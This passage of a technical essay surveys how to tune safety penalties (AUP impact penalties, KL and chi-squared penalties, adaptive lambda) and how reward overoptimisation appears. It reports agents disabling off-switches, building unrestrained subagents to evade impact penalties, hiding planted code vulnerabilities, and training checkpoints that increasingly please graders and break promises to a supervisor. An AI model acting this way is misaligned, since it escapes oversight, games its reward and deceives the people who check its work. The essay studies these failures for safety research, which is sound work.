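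If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, then staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 and being off is worth nothing. Yet the measured change from disabling the switch is only 1, not about 250. The change is calculated as if an agent that does nothing now will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards, and the best way to do that is to disable the switch then.

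A λ 250 times as large would restore the missing penalty, but it would also multiply the penalty for every harmless movement. The agent never reaches a goal at any λ above 1, so no single value lets this version both finish the crate task and leave the switch alone, and by that standard its objective is wrong. Turner and colleagues fixed it by giving the agent a perfect model of the gridworld and comparing what would follow if it did nothing after its first action, up to the ninth step. The fixed version got the best outcome in all five gridworlds at λ = 0.67.

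### Weakening the penalty until the agent is useful

When nobody can measure an agent's side effects, Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty strength, λ, until the agent is effective. The developer starts with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, then weakens it gradually and stops at the first useful behaviour. This reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough, and requires measuring only task performance, which is usually easy. With AUP, a λ above 1 is a cautious starting point because the agent earns nothing by reaching a goal.

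A developer who lowers λ in steps that are too large can skip the useful range. In the earlier example with three actions and an accurate meter, the agent chose the careful action when λ was between 2/3 and 8. A developer who starts at 30 and halves λ each time reaches 7.5 on the third try and finds the careful action. A developer who subtracts 10 each time goes from 10, where the agent does nothing, to 0, where it chooses the destructive action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise this problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and note an earlier warning by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. Smaller steps make skipping the range less likely but require more training runs. Repeated halving will find any range whose top is more than twice its bottom, provided the developer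 starts above it.

As λ falls, the first plan to beat doing nothing is the one with the most task value per unit of measured impact. To be safe, the rule also needs a useful and harmless plan to beat doing nothing before any harmful plan does.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where this goes wrong. An AI system earns reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction with the best balance of production and waste might release mostly toxic waste, while another releases more waste, but the waste is harmless. No λ works in their example, because the plant either stands idle or risks releasing toxins. With other numbers, a good λ exists but the rule never reaches it. Suppose the toxic reaction has a production value of 6 and releases 2 tonnes of waste, while the harmless one has a value of 10 and releases 5 tonnes.

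| λ | Score of toxic reaction | Score of harmless reaction | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −10 | stands idle |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | runs the toxic reaction |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | runs the harmless reaction |

The plant runs safely at any λ below 4/3. But a developer who lowers λ from a high value will stop just below 3, where the plant starts running but uses the toxic reaction. Lowering λ further to 1 would raise the measured waste from 2 tonnes to 5, which would look like a mistake to anyone who couldn't test for toxins.

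The rule fails in the off-switch gridworld too. An agent has to disable the switch to reach the goal, so a developer who waits for it to reach the goal will always end up with a disabled switch.

If the developer knows something about the harmful plans, the rule can be safe without a measurement of every harm. Suppose task values lie between 0 and 1, some harmless plan has a value of 0.4 and an impact of 1, and every harmful plan has an impact of at least 10. A harmful plan then scores at most 1 − 10λ, which is less than the harmless plan's 0.4 − λ whenever λ is above 0.067. By the time λ has fallen to 0.1, the agent must be following a harmless plan with a value of at least 0.3. The developer doesn't need to know what the harmful plans are, but needs good reason to believe that they all have a large measured impact, a condition that the toxic reaction violates.

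In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that developers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. A trial that looks useful and harmless would then be weak evidence that λ is high enough.

### Deriving λ from the chance of a correction

Another way to avoid measuring harm is to derive λ from something easier to estimate. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, imagine an agent that doesn't yet know its true goal. At each step there is a probability p that its designers will reveal it. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

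$$\bar R(s)-\frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(s^{\varnothing})-V_R(s)\big]$$

with future steps discounted by an additional factor of 1 − p. Here R̄ is the average of all the rewards the designers might have in mind, V_R(s) is how well the agent could do on reward R from situation s, and s^∅ is the situation it would be in if it had done nothing. The bracket therefore measures lost ability, and its coefficient is p/(1 − p). If the designers expect to correct the agent after about ten steps, p is 0.1 and the coefficient is 0.11. If they expect to do so after two, it is 1.

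The choice of λ then depends on the designers' own plans. But the average in the formula requires a list of possible true goals and their probabilities, and if the real goal is missing, the agent may destroy what that goal requires. The formula also assumes that the correction will arrive whatever the agent does. Unlike AUP, it rewards gains in ability, and the paper warns that an agent seeking ability might prevent people from correcting it.

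Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks safety above task reward instead of searching for a balance between them. It combines five terms, including an extension of AUP, and sets their weights so far apart that task reward never outweighs the safety terms. But a strict ranking needs a very good measure of impact. In the example with three actions, even the careful action does a little harm, so an agent that ranked avoiding harm strictly first would do nothing.

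### Objections that λ can't answer

λ can only make the measured impact count for more or less. Several objections to side-effect penalties concern the measurement itself, beginning with what it compares the agent's behaviour to.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues considered the vase on the conveyor belt. Suppose the penalty compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted, in which case the vase would have fallen and broken. Once the agent has rescued the vase and collected its reward, the intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. Putting it back on the belt costs no reward and removes the penalty, so every λ above zero favours putting it back, and a larger λ favours it more. In tests by Turner and colleagues, both a version of AUP and an earlier penalty by Krakovna's group did this. (Krakovna's group had found that their penalty avoided the problem if it didn't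 discount the future, so a setting could help, but not λ.)

AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but this also removes the incentive to clean up. In another example from Krakovna's group, which Lindner and colleagues recount, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may knock over a vase. If the penalty includes future effects, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Raising λ might keep the agent at home but wouldn't give it a reason to close the door.

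Krakovna's group proposed keeping the older comparison and also rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues reply that some tasks have no finished state, that the continuing reward might outweigh other side effects, and that it would give the agent a reason to resist being shut down. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving on a motorway would crash if it did nothing, and a stronger penalty for departing from inaction would make the crash more attractive.

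In a chaotic environment, almost every action has a high measured impact because it greatly changes the distant future. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent will do nothing unless λ is small, and that a small λ may permit real damage. Whether any λ works depends on how much the measured impacts differ. If walking registers 5 units of impact and a disaster 500, some λ can still separate them, but if both register about 500, none can. One proposed remedy is to compare probabilities averaged over outside disturbances instead of comparing two exact futures, which would change the measure and leave λ unchanged.

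Armstrong raised a more worrying problem in a series of posts about *subagents*, which are agents that the first agent builds. AUP limits only the first agent's own abilities. That agent could build a machine that pursues the task without restraint, designed so that the first agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals never changes, and then do nothing itself. Its measured impact would be zero, so the penalty would stay zero however large λ is.

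The objection has limits. Naiff and Goel explain that building a subagent gets around rules against gaining ability but not rules against losing it. It also doesn't directly help against penalties for changes to features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, because these penalties apply regardless of who causes the change. Building the subagent would also incur a penalty unless it accepted some restrictions, though Naiff and Goel consider these loose. No agent in the gridworlds could build anything, so those experiments provide no evidence either way. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says the dissertation offers no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

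Defenders of the penalty can fix the chemical plant example by choosing auxiliary goals that depend on clean water, so that the penalty is larger for toxic waste than for harmless waste. But someone then has to specify which effects matter, and the penalty was meant to make that unnecessary.

### Adjusting λ while the agent works

A developer can adjust λ in response to harm instead of finding it before deployment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a method related to conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that guarantees error rates without assuming much about the data. The paper's penalty resembles AUP's, but it replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as doing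 nothing.

In each round, the agent chooses the action with the highest task score minus λ times the penalty. The developer then observes the harm ℓ, a number from 0 to 1, and updates λ much as the Lagrangian method does:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(\ell-\alpha)$$

Here α is the average harm the developer will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo one fully harmful one.

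The guarantee is that after n rounds

$$\text{average harm}\;\leq\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof rests on the fact that λ rises whenever harm exceeds α. It can't rise far beyond λ̄, because the agent then does only the baseline action, which causes no harm. The total excess harm is therefore limited, and averaging it over more rounds makes it negligible. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the excess is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 rounds and 1 point after 1,100.

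The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses. But the baseline action must be harmless in every situation, and every other action must have a penalty above zero. If the overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, λ̄ may be very high and the guarantee will take longer to become useful.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model scored each patch.

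| Tolerated rate of vulnerable patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (always use the baseline patch) | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates are close to the targets, and nobody had to guess a good λ. However, the researchers planted the vulnerabilities themselves, so the update always used the correct answer about harm. A company would have to find the vulnerabilities in patches it had already deployed. The method still requires measuring harm, but after every action instead of before deployment.

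That measurement doesn't have to be perfect. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors that average to zero add a term to the bound that shrinks with more rounds, and that a delay of at most D rounds adds only D/n. Errors that are all in the same direction are more serious. If inspectors miss four out of five vulnerabilities, a measured rate of 5% may mean a true rate of 25%. If the judges like the harmful behaviour, as some users apparently liked GPT-4o's flattery, λ will fall when it should rise.

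The method also depends on some harm occurring. Every harmless round loosens the penalty until something goes wrong, unless the tolerated rate is zero, in which case λ can never come down. Overman and Bayati accept that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after one has happened.

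## Whether a working setting survives stronger optimisation

A coefficient that works for one model and one length of training sometimes produces worse behaviour with a larger model or a longer run. The stronger run may just need a new coefficient, which would make this a tuning failure. But if the objective is wrong, the early success was luck, because training hadn't yet optimised hard enough to produce the behaviour the formula rewards.

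A coefficient's working range is defined under perfect optimisation, so it excludes values that work only because training stopped early. If such a value fails under stronger optimisation but another value still works, the failure is a tuning failure. If no value works, the objective was wrong from the start and the training was too short to reveal it. Researchers have studied this most closely for the KL penalty.

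### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is trained harder against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward.

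The true reward rose at first and then fell as the model moved away from the base policy, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}$$

R is the gain in true reward, and α and β are fitted constants. (This β describes the shape of the curve and is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The peak is where the slope is zero:

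$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gain peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. It falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 148. If β is 0.3 instead, the peak moves out to a KL divergence of 106 and the gain there rises to 3.09. A developer who treated a KL divergence of 106 as safe and then switched to the proxy with β = 0.4 would gain only 0.69.

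In the experiments, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. More training data for the proxy also helped. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes.

The decline can be predictable. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The researchers chose a similar formula for this method, d(α − βd), using tests with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This supports the defenders of tuning, since a developer with some measurements of true reward could work out where to stop before true reward falls.

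### A penalty that acts like an early stop

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to the base policy, which affected the true reward much as stopping the run early would. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other settings, most of which they left at their defaults.

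If the result holds, a short run is a poor test of a weak penalty. Suppose true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 20. A strong penalty might hold the model there indefinitely, while a weak one might eventually let it drift to 150. A run that ends when both models have reached 20 would show no difference between the penalties. The weak penalty's later failure would be a tuning failure, because the strong penalty would still work.

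But changing the penalty only moves the model along the curve. To raise the curve, the developer needs a better proxy, for example one retrained on fresh comparisons as the model changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd log k to the true reward. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds add about 1.2 and four rounds add about 2.5, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

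Newer work finds the same general pattern. Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF describe training reward that keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaces people with a 70-billion-parameter model and uses proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula also includes the amount of preference data the proxy was trained on, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

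The penalty has become less common. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the penalty, including one with rule-based rewards. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

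Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary was better than one written by a person.

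This win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the models moved further from the base policy. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted these results too, though a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Models with weak penalties often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse during the rest of the first pass.

The largest model (6.9 billion parameters) was less prone to the problem than the smallest (1 billion), and it showed little or no decline under IPO. This may not contradict the earlier finding that the language model's size hardly matters, because in these methods the language model also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models gave better curves in the earlier work. Greater capability may therefore have improved the measurement of reward as well as the optimisation.

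To find the peak, a developer needs someone to judge the summaries, because Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between the training loss and the win rate.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

If the curve is smooth and has a peak, some distance is best, and a suitable penalty can hold the model there. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can't always provide this protection. Whether it does depends largely on how often the proxy makes enormous errors.

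People's heights are *light-tailed*, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth is *heavy-tailed*, since a few people have thousands of times the average. Formally, a random quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Suppose a trained model copies the base policy almost all the time, but with probability c/t it gives an answer whose proxy reward is above t. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c, however large t is. The KL cost is approximately

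$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

where P(X > t) is the chance that the base policy gives such an answer. The table shows the cost of gaining 10 points of average reward (c = 10) when that chance is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed.

| Reward threshold t | How often the model gives such an answer | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
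| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain the same 10 points with less and less divergence from the base policy by favouring more extreme answers, because their rewards grow fast enough to make up for their rarity. The same is true of a gain of 1,000 points or a million. So at every penalty strength, some policies earn arbitrarily high penalised reward while staying almost identical to the base policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes under these policies.

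Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward have the opposite effect. From here on, β again means the strength of the KL penalty. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

Because V and X are independent, the error does not affect how the policy shifts V. If V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, its new average is exactly 1/β, which is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the benefit grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, stronger optimisation does not weaken the case for tuning.

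To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts made of random tokens or written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score very highly. A chatbot that used the best of these 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search couldn't cover every possible text, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

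If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors weren't independent of the true reward. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for answers of middling quality (V between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers that the proxy overrates. Average quality stays below about 1 however weak the penalty is, instead of growing without limit.

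Even with heavy tails, training may never reach the useless policies, because they are one family of high-scoring policies among many. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with the true reward. The usual test for a wrong objective assumes a perfect optimiser, but here the formula has no best policy to find. Whether a given β works therefore depends on the path training takes, which is consistent with the package view. A bounded reward removes the problem but can create another where extremes matter. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

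### A penalty that grows faster

Another remedy is to penalise answers more heavily when they are rare under the base policy. The χ² divergence, which did well in Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of penalties, adds a penalty of about p²/q when a model gives an answer with probability p and the base policy gives it with probability q. For the heavy-tailed case in the first row of the table above, the penalty would be about 100,000 instead of 0.15. If the proxy reward has a finite standard deviation under the base policy, the gain in proxy reward cannot exceed that standard deviation times the square root of the χ² divergence.

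Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built this penalty into DPO. Their method, χPO, makes essentially one change to DPO's loss, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its base probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to roughly e^(1/β). Under χPO's penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, this lowers the limit from about 22,000 to about 11.

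They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. In one version, the base policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, and a terrible one, worth 0, with probability 0.005 each. The rest of the time it gives a fourth answer, also worth 0. About 13% of datasets of 100 comparisons would contain neither rare answer, and the learned reward could then easily swap their values. The table shows the true average reward after such a swap. The base policy earns 0.255, and always giving the decent answer would earn 0.5.

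| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

In this small version, DPO has a tuning failure, since with β at 0.2 it does nearly as well as χPO at its best. Huang and colleagues present this as a case that no β can rescue, but they need a more elaborate construction to rule out every β. The table does show that setting β slightly too low ruins DPO and only moderately harms χPO.

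To test longer training directly, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

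After one pass at the standard β of 0.05, DPO and χPO look equally good. With longer training, DPO deteriorates more, although χPO also loses 8.5 points by the fourth pass. A longer run may need a stronger penalty, and the experiment included no β above 0.05. The results show that χPO is less sensitive to β, but DPO might still work over a long run with a higher setting.

χPO still needs a β, and the best value depends on the true reward. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose that value from data. Their theory does offer a default that depends on the number of comparisons and a few other known quantities, in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

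### Failures that arrive suddenly

Smooth curves give a developer some warning, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with almost none. They used nine flawed proxies to train agents in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing. They then made the agents' neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

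| Fault in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell as agents grew | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the proxy rewarded average speed on a motorway, agents with networks above a certain size parked on the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example. Agents with smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. In tests on the smaller networks, the proxy would have appeared to work, and extrapolating the trend would not have predicted the change in behaviour.

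The kind of fault in the proxy suggests whether the failure is a tuning failure or a wrong objective. If only the weights are wrong, correct weights exist within the same family, so the failure is a tuning failure even if it appears only in large agents. One proxy of this kind gave too small a penalty for changing lanes, and small agents didn't exploit it. If the proxy leaves out a quantity or measures the wrong one, there may be no good weights to find. Nine proxies are too few to estimate how common each pattern is.

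A setting can also survive one kind of stronger optimisation and fail under another. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying caused no problem when Pan and colleagues used larger networks. But when they trained an agent on this proxy for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

### When training teaches a model to please the grader

In all these cases the true reward fell, so a good enough test could detect the failure. Longer training could also change why a model behaves well without changing how it behaves in ordinary tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in four checkpoints (saved copies) from successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

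The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model whose goal is to score well with the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers trained each checkpoint further on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded one thing and the developers wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy of each checkpoint on documents with the two preferences swapped, then compared how the copies behaved.

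Some documents concerned harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, though the trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed much less over the run, so the later models hadn't simply become more suggestible.

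In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When documents stated that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested only that condition would conclude that further training had made the model more honest.

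An honest model and a grader-pleasing one can earn the same reward during training, like the tied policies in the DPO counterexamples. Stopping earlier or using a stronger KL penalty might have limited the change, but neither would make the honest model score higher than the grader-pleasing one under the formula. The study followed one run and didn't vary these settings, so it can't show how much they would help.

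The late checkpoint might also have absorbed the documents better or recalled them more often during its longer reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the results. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. They also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.

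Gao and colleagues warned that the earlier curves might break down for models that could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

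## How to run a sweep and what it can show

A sweep can miss a good setting because the researcher varied the wrong thing, tried too few values or was unlucky with seeds. *Sensitivity analysis*, the study of how much a result changes when its inputs change, helps with the first problem.

### One setting at a time, or several together

The simplest plan is to pick a starting point, vary one setting while holding the rest fixed, then return to the starting point and vary the next. With four settings and five values of each, this takes 17 runs, compared with 625 for trying every combination.

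The lower-compute plan can miss *interactions*, where the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose a strong penalty makes training unstable unless the learning rate is low. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 60% | 60% |
| Strong penalty | 60% | 90% |

A researcher who starts with a weak penalty and a high learning rate, and changes one setting at a time, gets 60% in all three runs. Neither setting seems to matter, so the researcher never tries a stronger penalty and a lower learning rate together.

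*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid this by varying all the settings together and dividing the variance of the result Y among them:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the result's variance that setting Xᵢ causes on its own. The total index Tᵢ adds every interaction that involves Xᵢ. X₍∼ᵢ₎ stands for all the other settings. If the four cells in the table are equally likely, the result's variance is 168.75. The average result is 60 with a weak penalty and 75 with a strong one. Those two averages have a variance of 56.25, so the penalty's first-order index is 56.25/168.75 = 1/3. The learning rate's is also 1/3. The interaction between them accounts for the remaining 1/3, so each total index is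 2/3.

First-order indices alone can mislead. If the top-left cell were also 90%, the average would be 75% at each value of each setting. Both first-order indices would be zero, although both total indices would be 1.

Settings can interact in real methods, so that the choice of one changes how much the others matter. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found this in methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a model.

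Large studies often use measures that need less computation than Sobol indices. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained agents on fixed records of past behaviour, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets. They ranked settings by how consistently the score rose or fell as each one increased. Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three settings, but these often differed between datasets. This measure is close to zero for a setting whose best value lies in the middle of its range, so it could overlook a safety penalty that allows harm when it is too weak and stops the agent from acting when it is too strong.

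In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) compared each setting's values in the best 10% of trials with its values in all trials. A setting matters if its values in the best trials cluster anywhere, even in the middle of the range. The learning rate was consistently one of the two most important settings.

None of these measures shows whether any setting works. In the earlier example with a faulty meter, λ determines whether the agent does damage or does nothing, so λ has a high index even though its working range is empty.

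### What a failed search rules out

If a working range fills a fraction p of the searched space, the chance that n random trials all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the settings that work fill 5% of the search space, 60 random trials will all miss them with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty failures are therefore good evidence against a working range of that size, but poor evidence against one that fills 1%, which 60 trials would miss 55% of the time. No number of failures can prove that no setting works, but as a rule of thumb, n failures rule out working ranges larger than about 3/n of the space with 95% confidence, so ruling out a 1% range takes about 300 trials.

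The share of the search space that a good range fills also depends on how the researcher draws the values. In the earlier example with an accurate meter, the agent behaved well when λ was between 2/3 and 8. If the researcher draws λ evenly between 0 and 1,000, that range fills 0.7% of the space, and 60 trials miss it 64% of the time. If the draws are even on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1,000, the same range fills 18%, and the chance that all 60 trials miss it is about seven in a million.

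As a sweep covers more settings, the good region quickly becomes a smaller fraction of the search space. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five parameters, each of which must fall in a window covering 5% of its range. The good region is then 0.05⁵ of the space, or about 3 parts in 10 million, so even a million random trials would probably miss it.

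A single coefficient is easier to sweep, because evenly spaced values can't miss an unbroken range wider than the gap between them. Sixty such values would include at least one in any unbroken range that covers more than 1.7% of the space.

This assumes that every run inside the working range succeeds. If the range covers 5% of the search space and unlucky seeds or poor optimisation ruin half of the runs inside it, the chance that all 60 random trials fail rises from 4.6% to 22%.

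Researchers can also check afterwards whether they searched widely enough. Omi and colleagues compared how often the best 10% of trials had a setting close to the edge of its range with how often all trials did. The two shares were similar for most algorithms. They differed most for CQL, at 83.3% of the best trials and 78.5% of all trials. CQL also came last on the continuous-control tasks, so a wider search might have helped it a little. But the original CQL code did about as well as their tuned version on the tasks where they compared the two.

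### Seeds and the best of many runs

If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings and luck moves each score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than it really is. Averaging four seeds per setting halves this bias. Rerunning the winner with new seeds removes it, provided the researcher reports only the new runs.

A related problem arises when one method gets more trials than another. If F(v) is the share of trials that score v or less, the chance that the best of n trials scores v or less is F(v)ⁿ. Suppose one setting in ten scores 90 and the rest score 60. The best of five trials then averages 72, and the best of 20 averages 86. If a new method gets 20 trials and an old one gets five, the new method will seem 14 points better on average even if the two are identical. In 2019, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report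 the expected best score for each number of trials, so that readers can compare methods at the same number.

Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated how the expected score of four optimisers changed with the number of trials by repeatedly drawing small samples from 100 settings of each. DiLoCo had the best expected score with five trials or fewer, because almost none of its settings failed badly. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon scored higher because their best settings were better than DiLoCo's.

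Extra seeds can't replace a wider search. In 92% of the cases that Omi and colleagues examined, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so which setting scored highest depended partly on luck. They therefore chose a setting at the 95th percentile instead of the best one and trained it with five seeds.

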